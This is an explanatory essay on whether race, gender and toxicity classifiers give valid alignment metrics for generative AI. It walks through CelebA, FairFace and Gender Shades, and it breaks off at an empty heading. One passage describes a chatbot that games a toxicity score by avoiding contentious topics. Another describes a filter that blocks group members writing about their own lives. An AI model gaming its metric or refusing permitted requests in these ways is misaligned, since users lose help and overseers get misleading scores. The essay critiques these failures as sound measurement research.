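# Validity of alignment metrics that use automated race, gender and toxicity classifiers

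## Labels from one model as targets for another

Developers of generative AI often use one model to evaluate another, because a generative model can produce millions of images or replies, far more than people can inspect. They run a sample of the outputs through an attribute classifier, a model that assigns a social label, such as perceived gender, perceived race or toxicity, to an image or a text. They then combine the labels into a score and treat it as evidence of alignment, meaning how far the generative model's behavior matches what its developers or users want. Some developers also train the generative model to improve the score.

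Suppose a developer asks an image generator for 1,000 pictures of "a doctor", and a classifier labels 300 of the faces female and the rest male. The measured group share of women, the fraction of outputs that depict them, is 0.30. If the developer has decided that half the doctors should be women, that even split is the target distribution, and the generator misses it by 20 percentage points.

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 prompts to a chatbot. A classifier gives each reply a toxicity score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely people are to judge the text toxic. Twenty replies score above 0.5, so the developer reports a toxicity rate of 2%.

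The two cases differ in subject, but the same chain of steps leads to each number.

| Step | Image generator | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Gender bias in pictures of doctors | Toxic language |
| Label set | "Male", "female" | "Toxic", "not toxic" |
| Annotators | People who sorted photographs of faces | People who rated online comments |
| Classifier | A model that learned to imitate the sorting | A model that learned to imitate the ratings |
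| Summary number | Share of doctors under "female" | Share of replies above 0.5 |
| Training target | A share of 0.5 | A share near zero |

The instrument is everything that turns outputs into numbers: the label set, the annotators' guidelines, the classifier, the threshold and the rule for combining scores. Each part affects the final number. If there are only two labels, annotators must put every face into one of two groups, and a classifier trained on their answers cannot output a third. Raising the toxicity threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the chatbot's toxicity rate even though its replies are the same.

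### Describing, comparing and training

If a classifier labels 300 of 1,000 generated pictures of doctors "female", the developer can report that count regardless of how accurate the classifier is. To estimate the share that the classifier would label "female" across the generator's pictures of doctors in general, the developer must account for sampling error. The standard error of the share is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 0.014, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.33. To claim that 30% of the doctors look like women, the developer also needs evidence that the labels match what people see.

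Comparing measurements requires further conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, illustrate them with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The difference is a fact about the people in the trial. Extending it to future patients is an inference, and calling the new treatment "superior" is an evaluation, since side effects and cost may matter too. The two measurements must also be of the same quantity. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under the other would be invalid, however many patients took part. Comparing one chatbot's average toxicity score with another's share of replies scoring above 0.5 is invalid for the same reason.

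Using identical procedures is also not quite enough to make two generators comparable. If one generator favors a soft, painterly style in which the classifier misreads more women as men, part of the difference between the two generators' shares of women comes from style. An error that shifts both shares by the same amount cancels out of the difference, even though it would bias either share reported alone. But researchers have to show that the errors are equal, and they can't do so with a confidence interval, which covers only sampling variation.

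Using a classifier's labels as training targets requires the most evidence that the classifier is valid, because training changes the outputs it has to label. A developer can check the classifier against the pictures or replies that the present model produces, but training then pushes the model toward whatever improves the score, including outputs that nobody checked and that the classifier may get wrong. This can lead to over-optimization, in which the score improves but the quality it is meant to measure does not. For instance, a chatbot could lower its toxicity score by avoiding every topic on which people tend to quarrel, without treating its users any better.

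In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) reviewed the use of large language models as judges of other models' text. They found the judges used both to score models and to improve them, through rewards or feedback during training. Evidence that supports the first use does not automatically support the second. The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and the actions people take on it, not to the test itself. On his account, interpreting a score requires evidence about what it means. Acting on it also requires evidence that the score is relevant to the purpose and useful in the setting, and a full justification weighs values and social consequences as well. A developer who turns a toxicity classifier into a training signal therefore has to justify that use separately,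 even if the classifier works well for sorting readers' comments on a news site.

### From concept to measurements

Political scientists faced a version of this problem when they tried to score countries on democracy. In *Measurement Validity* (2002), Robert Adcock and David Collier argued that researchers should separate disputes about a concept from disputes about its measurement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues, in *Position* (2025), adapt Adcock and Collier's four-level framework to generative AI. The first level, the background concept, is the full range of meanings people attach to a word such as "toxicity". The second, the systematized concept, is one explicit definition within that range, tied to things an observer can detect. Psychologists would call it a construct. The third level is the instrument, and the fourth is the measurements it produces.

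Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups, which is close to toxicity. They first limit the background concept to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Then they draw on linguistics and social psychology to identify observable signs, such as likening a group to animals, objects or a disease. The indicator for each sign is the number of times it occurs in an output. They add these counts to measure the amount of demeaning text in one output, then add the results across outputs to get the total for a set.

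The team hires annotators or trains a classifier only in the next stage, operationalization. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to read them, and crowdworkers cost the least but may need more training. The annotators need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and pilot rounds to reveal ambiguities. The team then draws a sample of outputs, applies the instrument and questions the results.

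Separating the definition from the instrument lets people with different expertise criticize each one. A disabled reader may object to the definition because the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational", and needs no knowledge of machine learning to do so. Finding a fault in the instrument, such as a bug that drops one count from the sum, requires someone who can read the code.

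For the image generator, the conceptual argument would start with defining "gender bias in pictures of doctors", which is earlier than most developers start. The phrase could mean a departure from an even split between men and women, a departure from the actual share of women among doctors in some country, or a tendency to show women doctors in subordinate poses. The first two definitions lead to different target distributions. Under the third, the share of women is the wrong measure.

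Wallach and colleagues contend that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a background concept to a measuring instrument without defining the concept precisely. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, whose crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) make the same criticism of unfairness metrics in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*. Social scientists often skip the definition too when they use a language model to label data, even though the framework comes from their own disciplines. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) collected every paper in eight leading journals from 2022 to late 2025 in which researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept.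 They found 50 such tasks in 27 papers, and in 29 of the tasks the researchers named the concept without defining it. One prompt, for example, asked whether a post was offensive without telling the model what "offensive" meant.

### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, introduced computer scientists working on fairness to the tests social scientists use to evaluate measurements. One test is reliability, which means that similar inputs, perhaps at different times, should yield similar outputs. As an example of unreliability, they cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose computed effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. To check reliability for the chatbot, a developer could save the 1,000 replies and score them again six months later. If the toxicity rate doubled because the classifier's vendor had released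 an update, the increase would not reflect any change in the chatbot.

Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between human raters out of their account of reliability because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. This omission is hard to justify for attribute classifiers, which are trained to reproduce human judgments.

Construct validity is how well the evidence supports the claim that a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree, and they distinguish seven kinds of evidence for it. One is face validity, which is whether the measurements look plausible. If a classifier gives a thank-you note a toxicity score of 0.9, something is wrong, but a plausible score is only weak evidence that the classifier measures toxicity.

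Content validity is the extent to which an instrument covers all of a construct and nothing else. A toxicity classifier that reacts only to swearing misses polite contempt, and a gender classifier that relies on hair length includes something other than gender in its measurement. How the scores are combined also matters. Nine harmless replies scored 0 and one threat scored 0.9 have the same average, 0.09, as ten replies scored 0.09 each. An average therefore works well for a construct in which mild rudeness adds up, but poorly for one in which a single threat is the whole concern.

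Convergent validity is agreement with accepted measurements of the same construct, for example between the share of women a classifier reports and the share a careful panel of viewers reports. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measurement gives a false sense of security. Two gender classifiers that learned from the same photographs may well agree because they make the same mistakes. Discriminant validity means that measurements of different constructs differ. A letter of condolence is sad but not toxic, so a toxicity score that rises with sadness is partly measuring mood.

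A measure has predictive validity if it helps predict related facts that were not used to produce it. Toxicity scores, for example, should help predict which replies users report. A measure has hypothesis validity if its results agree with something already known about the construct, such as that replies to requests for insults are more toxic than replies to requests for recipes. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the distinction between the two is blurred.

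Consequential validity, the last kind, concerns the effects of using the measurement. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a developer who suppresses text that an instrument flags as demeaning to certain groups, which also blocks members of those groups when they ask for help writing about their own lives. Jacobs and Wallach point to American school districts that tied teachers' jobs to computed effectiveness scores. Teachers then began to "teach to the test".

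Researchers disagree about how much consequences should count. Jacobs and Wallach hold that people should not use a measurement in a context where doing so would compromise values worth upholding. Messick, who brought consequences into validity theory, took a stricter view and refused to treat "consequential validity" as a separate type. He counted a bad outcome against validity only when it came from a defect in the measurement. The measurement may leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), as with the polite contempt above, or pick up something unrelated to it (construct-irrelevant variance), as with sadness. Messick considered bad outcomes of an accurate measurement a problem of social policy. If an accurate count of women among generated doctors led a company to adopt a foolish target, he would blame the policy, not the count. Messick's view makes it clearer what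 a developer should repair, though under either view the developer should examine the consequences.

Researchers rarely gather more than one of these kinds of evidence. Desai and colleagues surveyed 50 tasks, of which 8 had no validation and 28 had only one kind, usually convergent validation, which is a comparison with reference labels. Chehbouni and colleagues describe the same habit in research on language models as judges, and they doubt the human ratings used for comparison. Researchers who tested such judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, asked about "fluency" in varying words and on scales as different as 1–3 and 1–100, whereas the original raters had used a scale of 1–5.

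### When the labels are in dispute

Developers also usually define a classifier's accuracy as its agreement with reference labels. Wallach and colleagues report that practitioners ask why a labeled dataset is not enough, and answer that it tests only one narrow notion of validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave a fuller answer in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the paper that established the term. They observed that checking a test against a criterion works only for someone who accepts the criterion as an adequate definition of what is being measured. Their example is a test for "compulsive rigidity" that records whether patients count the dots in a drawing, with psychiatrists' ratings as the criterion. A psychiatrist rates one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening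 blotters, in which case the rating is no more authoritative than the test. Annotators' labels serve as the criterion for a toxicity classifier, just as the psychiatrist's rating does for the dot test.

Cronbach and Meehl also supply the best argument for the classifier, which is that a measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot, and later they trusted thermometers over their skin. In principle, a classifier could likewise become a better judge than the annotators it learned from. But people had good reasons to trust thermometers more, because observers agreed on the readings, melting points came out nearly the same each time, and the kinetic theory of gases eventually explained why. A toxicity classifier easily meets the first of these standards, since the same model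 gives everyone the same score. It is much less clear what fixed reference points, comparable to melting points, could be used to check its scores.

People who disagree about toxicity may not be making mistakes that better evidence would correct. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) described concepts whose proper use involves endless disputes about their proper use, with respectable arguments on every side. He imagined a bowling championship with no points or judges, in which each team has its own style. One team's supporters prize speed, another's prize direction, and each group holds that its team plays the game best. Gallie's real examples included art, democracy and social justice.

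Gallie set strict conditions for calling a concept essentially contested. The concept must credit some valued achievement. That achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently, and it must be open to change as circumstances change. Each side must know that others contest its use of the concept. To distinguish such a concept from a merely confused one, Gallie added that all sides must look back to a common example and that their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain the achievement.

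Jacobs and Wallach call fairness, race and gender "essentially contested". In Gallie's original sense, the term applies to concepts that credit someone or something with a valued achievement. Fairness fits that sense well, but race and gender fit less well, since being a woman, for example, is not an achievement. Toxicity is at least a judgment, though one of blame. Jacobs and Wallach use the term more loosely, for any construct with several context-dependent and sometimes conflicting understandings. Others also depart from Gallie's usage, and Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, traces the diverging readings partly to the obscurity of Gallie's own thesis. Being contested in the looser sense is enough to cause problems for measurement.

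Two defensible definitions of toxicity, one that counts friendly swearing and one that does not, might disagree on 100 of 1,000 replies. A classifier that perfectly reproduces labels made under the first definition would be 100% accurate by those labels and 90% accurate by labels made under the second. Neither figure shows which definition a chatbot's developer should adopt. Majority voting among annotators hides this question without settling it. When five annotators split three to two on a reply, the dataset records only the majority's label, and a classifier that matches it is scored as fully correct.

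Contested concepts can still be measured. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that researchers state which understanding of a concept they are measuring, because in practice people will keep wanting to measure contested concepts. Some traditions are stricter and require a single agreed understanding before validity can be discussed. By Jacobs and Wallach's standard, the developer of the image generator can make the modest claim that most adults in a given country would see a woman in about 30% of the pictures, and can test it by asking some of them. Claiming that the generator is biased also requires an argument about what the share should be, which accuracy figures cannot provide.

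Jacobs and Wallach are even warier about race and gender. They prefer that people report their own, and they call inference from observable traits fraught even when researchers validate it carefully. A doctor generated by a model has no identity to report, so researchers can only measure an observer's perception.

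## What race and gender labels stand for

The photographs and labels used to train a classifier determine whose perception its label on a generated picture records, and which answers that person could choose from. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained an image generator to balance its pictures of people at work by gender and race. To adjust gender alone, they used a classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For race, they used one trained on FairFace, a collection of faces mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

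### CelebA and the attribute "Male"

Liu, Luo and colleagues built CelebA to teach software to recognize facial attributes (*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, 2014). It holds about 200,000 photographs of some 10,000 celebrities, each with forty yes-or-no attributes such as "Eyeglasses", "Pointy Nose", "Attractive" and "Male". It has no "Female" attribute, so researchers read a "no" under "Male" as female. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of the dataset, follows this convention but interprets the two values as perceived categories that outsiders assigned, not as information about the celebrities' own gender identities or biological sex.

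Very little is known about the annotators who labeled CelebA. Liu and colleagues credit the labels to "a professional labeling company", and *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) notes that they give no further description. *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes another paper that describes the annotators as 50 paid men and women, aged 20 to 30, from mainland China. If that is right, the "Male" label records how these 50 young adults perceived photos of celebrities. Users of the dataset cannot tell whether the annotators judged by the face, the clothes or a name they recognized, or what they did when unsure.

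A classifier that learns gender from CelebA also learns it from unusual pictures. Professional photographers took them, and the subjects' jobs include looking a certain way. The dataset's other attributes include "Heavy Makeup" and "Wearing Lipstick."

### FairFace and its seven races

CelebA has no race labels, so *Fairness GAN* used skin type instead, sorting one photograph of each celebrity on a scale from ivory to very dark brown and copying the label to that person's other photographs. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) calls skin color a poor substitute for race because it changes with lighting, varies widely within a group, and can change over a person's life. It also argues that race has many dimensions while brightness has only one. In its measurements, skin color could not separate East Asian faces from White ones, so *FairFace* used people's direct judgments of race.

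FairFace sorts faces into seven racial groups: White, Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern. It started with the US Census Bureau's categories, then distinguished Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces because these groups "look clearly distinct". It dropped the categories for Native Americans and for Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders because very few of their faces turned up while photographs were being collected. The paper acknowledges that Latino is often considered an ethnicity, which it defines by culture, but treats it as a race that annotators can judge from the face.

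The list mixes colors, regions and a nationality because part of it comes from American administrative practice, part from the researchers' sense of who looks different from whom, and part from who appeared in the photographs. Kärkkäinen and Joo acknowledged in the 2019 version of their paper that "Race is not a discrete concept". They omitted that sentence from the version published in 2021, though they did name the annotators' subjectivity as a potential drawback. Their assumption about Latino faces looks weak on their own evidence, since their classifier agreed with annotators on only about a quarter of such faces in photographs from outside the dataset.

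Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labeled each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted any label that at least two of them chose. If all three disagreed, three more workers labeled the face, and if they also all disagreed, the researchers discarded it. This rule removed some of the faces whose race people found hardest to label, but it could not remove a face for ambiguous gender, because at least two of three people choosing between two labels must agree.

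Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on these first labels, ran it on the same faces and rechecked by hand every label that differed from the model's prediction. This presumably caught many careless answers, but it would have missed mistakes that the annotators made consistently, because the model would have reproduced them.

### Merging and dropping categories

Shen and colleagues later found that some FairFace groups were hard for classifiers to distinguish, so they merged the groups into four classes. White, Middle Eastern and Latino became one class, East and Southeast Asian became another, and Black and Indian each remained a separate class. They set a target of 25% for each class. Shen and colleagues write that FairFace has eight categories, but they name only seven, the same number the dataset paper defines.

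Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, developed a method for varying the race and gender of several people within one generated picture. They too kept four races, White, Black, Asian and Indian, but dropped Middle Eastern and Latino altogether, citing the same confusion between categories. Their formula for racial balance divides by the number of faces in those four categories, so a face that the classifier labels Latino is not counted.

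Both changes have a reasonable motive. Four categories that a classifier can mostly tell apart may give a more useful count than seven that it often confuses. Kärkkäinen and Joo themselves merged groups when they compared FairFace with datasets that had fewer categories. But changing the categories also changes which sets of pictures count as balanced.

Shen and colleagues score imbalance by averaging the absolute difference in share over every pair of classes. With four classes, the score is 0 when the shares are equal and 0.5 when every face is in one class. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön use a deviation ratio. They find the class whose share is furthest from 25% and divide that difference by 75 percentage points, so the ratio is 0 when the shares are equal and 1 when every face is in one class. The table shows both scores for three imaginary generators, assuming that the classifier labels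 every face as a viewer would.

| Number of faces | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle Eastern | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Latino | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| East and Southeast Asian | 250 | 200 | 100 |
| Black | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| Indian | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| Average gap, after merging | 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Deviation ratio, after dropping | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

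Generator A gets a perfect result on both scores even though it never draws a Middle Eastern or Latino person. Generator B draws all seven FairFace groups equally often, but it comes out as biased on both scores. Its average gap of 0.17 is larger than the 0.12 that Shen and colleagues report for their generator after training it for racial balance, which reduced the gap from 0.42. Generator C draws mostly Middle Eastern and Latino people. This imbalance shows up in the merged categories but not in the deviation ratio, which excludes 600 of the generator's 1,000 faces.

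In Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's method, the short list of labels affects the pictures as well as the score. Unless the user specifies otherwise, the system randomly assigns each person it detects one of eight combinations of race and gender. None of these is Latino or Middle Eastern, so the system never assigns those groups by default, and the metric cannot detect their absence.

A "balanced" result for gender has a similar gap, since both teams count only men and women. A generator that drew 1,000 androgynous doctors would get a perfect score if the classifier labeled half of them male. Shen and colleagues' generator did seem to produce more figures that blended male and female characteristics when they trained it on several kinds of prompt at once.

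Both teams acknowledge that they simplify. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön say they chose their categories because classifiers identify them reliably and existing datasets cover them. Shen and colleagues write that letting face classifiers define the groups may marginalize people with atypical features, that their method does not help people who are nonbinary or of mixed race, and that they know of no completely satisfactory solution. But their training method accepts other target distributions, so a developer with a better classifier could aim at seven groups or at unequal shares.

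### What a generated person can have

The word "gender" covers several things that may not match in the same person. Dong and Wang (2026) distinguish the main ones in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or some other gender. Gender expression is what the person shows to others, influenced by that identity and by social norms. Perceived gender is how others interpret that expression. Gender as a social position, an idea they take from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, is how other people view and treat someone and how this shapes the person's social, legal and economic life.

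Dong and Wang give the example of a woman named Alex. Someone who reads her name might assume she is a man, and someone who meets her might assume she is a woman. Her perceived gender changes with the setting while her identity stays the same.

Dong and Wang conclude that, of these, a generated person has only aspects such as perceived gender. A generated person has no identity because the picture shows no real person. Strictly speaking, it has no expression either, because nobody chose the clothes or haircut to be seen in a certain way, although viewers will read them as if somebody had. A generated doctor also has no social position, since no one pays or promotes her, but the picture can depict one, for example by placing the women behind the men.

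When a user asks for a picture of a real person, such as a living politician, the person depicted does have a gender identity, and a classifier can contradict it. A user can also specify an identity by asking for "a nonbinary doctor", and a classifier with only two gender labels cannot record whether the image matches the request.

The same reasoning works for race. A generated face has no ancestors, community or self-description, which leaves only the race that viewers perceive.

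### The case against classification

In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Keyes argues that automatic gender recognition could never suit transgender people, because a system that includes them while defining their gender without their consent is "a contradiction in terms" (quoted in Dong and Wang). A more accurate classifier would not meet this objection, because a machine would still be deciding a matter on which the person should have the last word. Keyes also warns that someone could install such systems to control who enters a bathroom, with potentially violent enforcement.

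Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) evaluated commercial facial analysis services in *How Computers See Gender*. According to Dong and Wang, they showed that such systems in effect reduce gender to presentation. They also observed that simple image classifiers ignore the captions in which people on social media state or imply their gender. Such classifiers disregard what people say about themselves and discard good evidence. Scheuerman and colleagues considered it an improvement to use features people have more control over, such as clothing, makeup and hairstyle, though this would have its own problems.

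*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) argues that a study's purpose determines which meaning of race is relevant. As Dong and Wang summarize it, perceived race matters for racial profiling, because police officers act on what they see, while the race people identify with matters more for public health statistics and political mobilization. A dataset with a single "race" column therefore cannot suit every purpose, however carefully annotators label it.

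Dong and Wang add two criticisms that apply even when no individual is insulted. The first is that people constantly renegotiate what a man or a woman looks like, but a classifier's boundary stays fixed until the developer changes it. Some transgender people have used gender recognition software to check whether others would see them as they wish, and they had to adapt their appearance to the software because they could not dispute its results. The second criticism is that the labels either leave out everyone who is neither a man nor a woman or put them all into one catch-all category.

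Kärkkäinen and Joo reported in 2021 that most commercial vision services no longer offered a race classifier. They attributed this to embarrassing incidents, such as Google Photos labeling Black people as gorillas, and the resulting damage to companies' reputations. These concerns are about errors, whereas Keyes's objection would apply even to a classifier that made none. Researchers who audit image generators still needed race labels after the withdrawal, so they were left dependent on research models such as FairFace and on its list of categories.

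### Dong and Wang's reply

Dong and Wang accept the critics' case but deny that it settles whether the measurements are valid. They distinguish validity from legitimacy, which is whether a prediction deserves social authority. In their sense, a gender prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they hold that every gender prediction does so to some degree. They also borrow the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between restricting a right, which always needs a justification, and violating it, which is restricting it without one. Their view therefore does not amount to a ban on gender prediction.

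In a thought experiment meant to show that validity is separate from legitimacy, an oppressive state has an algorithm that correctly identifies the people the state wants to mistreat. The algorithm works, but nobody should accept its authority.

To study whether recruiters who find candidates online discriminate against women, researchers could guess from candidates' photographs what gender recruiters would perceive. This is illegitimate, but it can give a valid measurement because recruiters respond to what they see. Asking the candidates for their gender identity is legitimate but may measure the wrong thing. For the wage gap between men and women, however, Dong and Wang judge self-reported identity to be the valid basis and guesses from photographs to be both illegitimate and invalid.

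Their defense covers only what they call imputation, which is prediction used only to audit or describe something in the aggregate. It also covers only traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, and not oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms. They take this distinction from the writer Julia Serano. Traditional sexism often depends on appearance. For example, a man who catcalls women in the street may also catcall a nonbinary person he takes for a woman. A count based on perceived gender can therefore capture something real about traditional sexism.

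Dong and Wang consider the method unsuitable for measuring oppositional sexism. Sorting everyone into men and women disregards the people this form of sexism targets, and would probably miss discrimination against those who are neither. Drawing on Scheuerman and colleagues, they allow one possible exception, since a tool that recognized the visible markers of underrepresented genders could measure some of this discrimination.

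In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimates of borrowers' race to detect racial disparities in car loans, and opponents of the agency attacked the estimates as statistically invalid. Dong and Wang argue that if researchers declared all such estimates worthless in principle, anyone who wants discrimination to stay hidden could use that against attempts to measure it. They still want auditors to use such estimates only for benefits that no reasonable alternative can achieve, to define the concept being estimated as narrowly as possible and to report aggregates.

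Generated images are one of the easiest cases for this defense because they contain no real person to misgender and the audit is about perceived gender. The objections about norms and labels remain, but Dong and Wang note that researchers can weaken them by comparing generated images with clusters of reference images instead of assigning a gender directly.

The argument shows that such measurements can be valid, but whether a particular classifier produces valid measurements has to be established with evidence about that classifier. The argument also supports auditing much better than training. When Shen and colleagues train a generator, they assign individual pictures a target class and adjust the generator until the classifier's output fits. This goes beyond describing a process in the aggregate, and it strengthens the objection about norms, because the generator learns to draw whatever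 the classifier recognizes as a man or a woman.

### Perceived by whom?

In a footnote, Dong and Wang consider whose perception of race or gender matters. They answer that it is often the perception of the person who might discriminate, and that the exact observer matters less because structural discrimination is by definition widespread. For an audit of résumés, they recommend surveying recruiters.

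By this standard, the usual labels for generated images reflect the wrong people's judgments. The relevant perceivers are the people who will look at the images, such as a magazine's readers or pupils using a textbook. But the labels come from a classifier trained on the judgments of CelebA and FairFace annotators, who looked at photographs of other people and never saw the generated images.

The classifier also uses different evidence from a human viewer. Shen and colleagues crop each generated picture to the face before they classify it, whereas a viewer also sees the clothes, the posture and the room. Dong and Wang make a similar criticism of studies of gender in film, because audiences go by voices and forms of address as well as faces. Classifiers can also rely on cues that no viewer would mention. Dong and Wang cite Meister and colleagues (2023), who found that features such as the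 background color predicted gender even after they removed the person from the picture.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön checked the FairFace classifier without asking viewers to label the faces. They asked image generators for groups such as three Black women and counted a label as correct if it matched the request. The race labels matched for about 96% of faces. But if a generator draws a stereotype of a Black woman and the classifier recognizes it, the label still counts as correct. The check also included only the four races that the researchers had kept.

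For gender, these gaps probably have little effect on a simple count. Young adults in China and readers in Chicago would likely agree about the gender of most pictured doctors, and a developer can check this by showing a few hundred of the pictures to the intended audience. The disagreements will concentrate on androgynous or heavily stylized figures. Some disagreement of this kind would not much change the measured share of women among doctors, but it would undermine a claim about how a generator treats people who do not look clearly male or female. This fits Dong and Wang's view of where the method fails.

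### Whether the reply extends to race

Dong and Wang say that many of their arguments may apply to other attributes, but they leave the connection to future work. Their central step does apply to race. As Hanna and colleagues argue, some forms of discrimination depend on perceived race. Perceived race is also the only race a generated person has. If nearly every chief executive that a generator draws looks white to nearly everyone, an audit that reports this has identified a real pattern in the images.

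Deciding whose perception should count is harder for race than for gender, because it affects which categories are available as well as which one a face is assigned. Most viewers anywhere will understand a request to sort faces into men and women, even if they object to it, but racial categories differ between countries. FairFace's start from an American census, while Dong and Wang mention that the French state does not codify racial categories. An annotator in Texas might call a face Latino that a viewer in Buenos Aires would call white. Neither is misperceiving the face, so a larger or more careful panel would not resolve the difference.

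Merged categories are the hardest to defend as measures of perceived race. Shen and colleagues combine White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one class because classifiers confuse them, but few viewers would see them as a single group. Part of the merger follows an existing convention, since older datasets put Middle Eastern faces under White. Still, a 25% share for the combined class does not correspond to anyone's perception of race.

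Dong and Wang's argument about legitimacy also needs reworking for race. Their test is whether a prediction restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. People commonly take race to depend on ancestry and community recognition as well as self-identification, so restricting self-determination can't be all that is wrong with assigning a race to someone. This matters less for generated faces, because there is no real person who could be wronged.

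The distinction between traditional and oppositional sexism also has no ready racial counterpart. The closest may be the difference between discrimination against people whom others see as members of a racial group and discrimination against people whose race others cannot place. Group shares can show that a generator seldom draws people who look Black, but they don't measure how it depicts people of ambiguous or mixed appearance. A classifier trained on FairFace is poorly suited to finding such people because Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the faces on which their annotators could not agree.

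## Accuracy of race and gender classifiers

A classifier's measured accuracy depends on the reference labels it is tested against. For race and gender, researchers have taken these labels from names and titles, hashtags, public records, human annotators and the prompts used to generate images. The same classifier can therefore score much higher in one test than in another.

### Gender Shades and later tests

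In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three services that labeled faces male or female, offered to developers in spring 2017 by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (86% in one), so Buolamwini and Gebru built a benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They assigned gender from each politician's name, title and photograph. Because racial categories vary between countries, they grouped faces by skin type instead, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. They counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

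| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% wrong | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% wrong | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% wrong | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The first column alone does not show that two of the services mislabeled a third of darker-skinned women. The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of "female" labels that were wrong. But the counts add up only if the figures are the share of women whom a service labeled male, so the paper seems to have swapped two terms. The distinction matters to anyone who uses the figures to correct a count.

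Poor photographs do not explain the gap, because it persisted on the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent. On those, Microsoft's service mislabeled 23.8% of darker women and no one else. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that skin color was partly a proxy for facial shape or for styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair, and investigated the question in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). According to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021), that study found that skin type by itself had a minimal effect, while lip, eye and cheek shape and makeup seemed to matter more.

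All three companies released new versions within about seven months of the audit. By August 2018 the gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's service, which the first audit had not covered, mislabeled 31% of the darker-skinned women that month.

When Qiu and colleagues reran the benchmark, Microsoft's and Amazon's classifiers were each right on about 96% of darker-skinned women, but the researchers warned that the companies might by then have trained on the benchmark's pictures. The researchers' own classifier, trained without those pictures, was right on only 80%. They also tested all three classifiers on MORPH, a collection of about 127,000 mugshot-style photographs with recorded race and gender. All three were more than 99% accurate on white men, but on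 African-American women Microsoft's was 96.3% accurate, Amazon's 92.9% and the researchers' own 82.8%. The commercial classifiers had improved a great deal since 2017, but the groups ranked in much the same order of accuracy.

Research classifiers can also lose accuracy on a new set of photographs, even when the mix of people is similar. In *Multiaccuracy* (2018), a gender classifier trained on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs that Shen and colleagues also used, was 98.4% accurate on CelebA's test photographs. Its accuracy fell to 94.4% on another set with a similar demographic makeup. Nearly all the loss was on women. The classifier mislabeled 23.1% of them, compared with 0.7% of the men.

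### Transgender and nonbinary people

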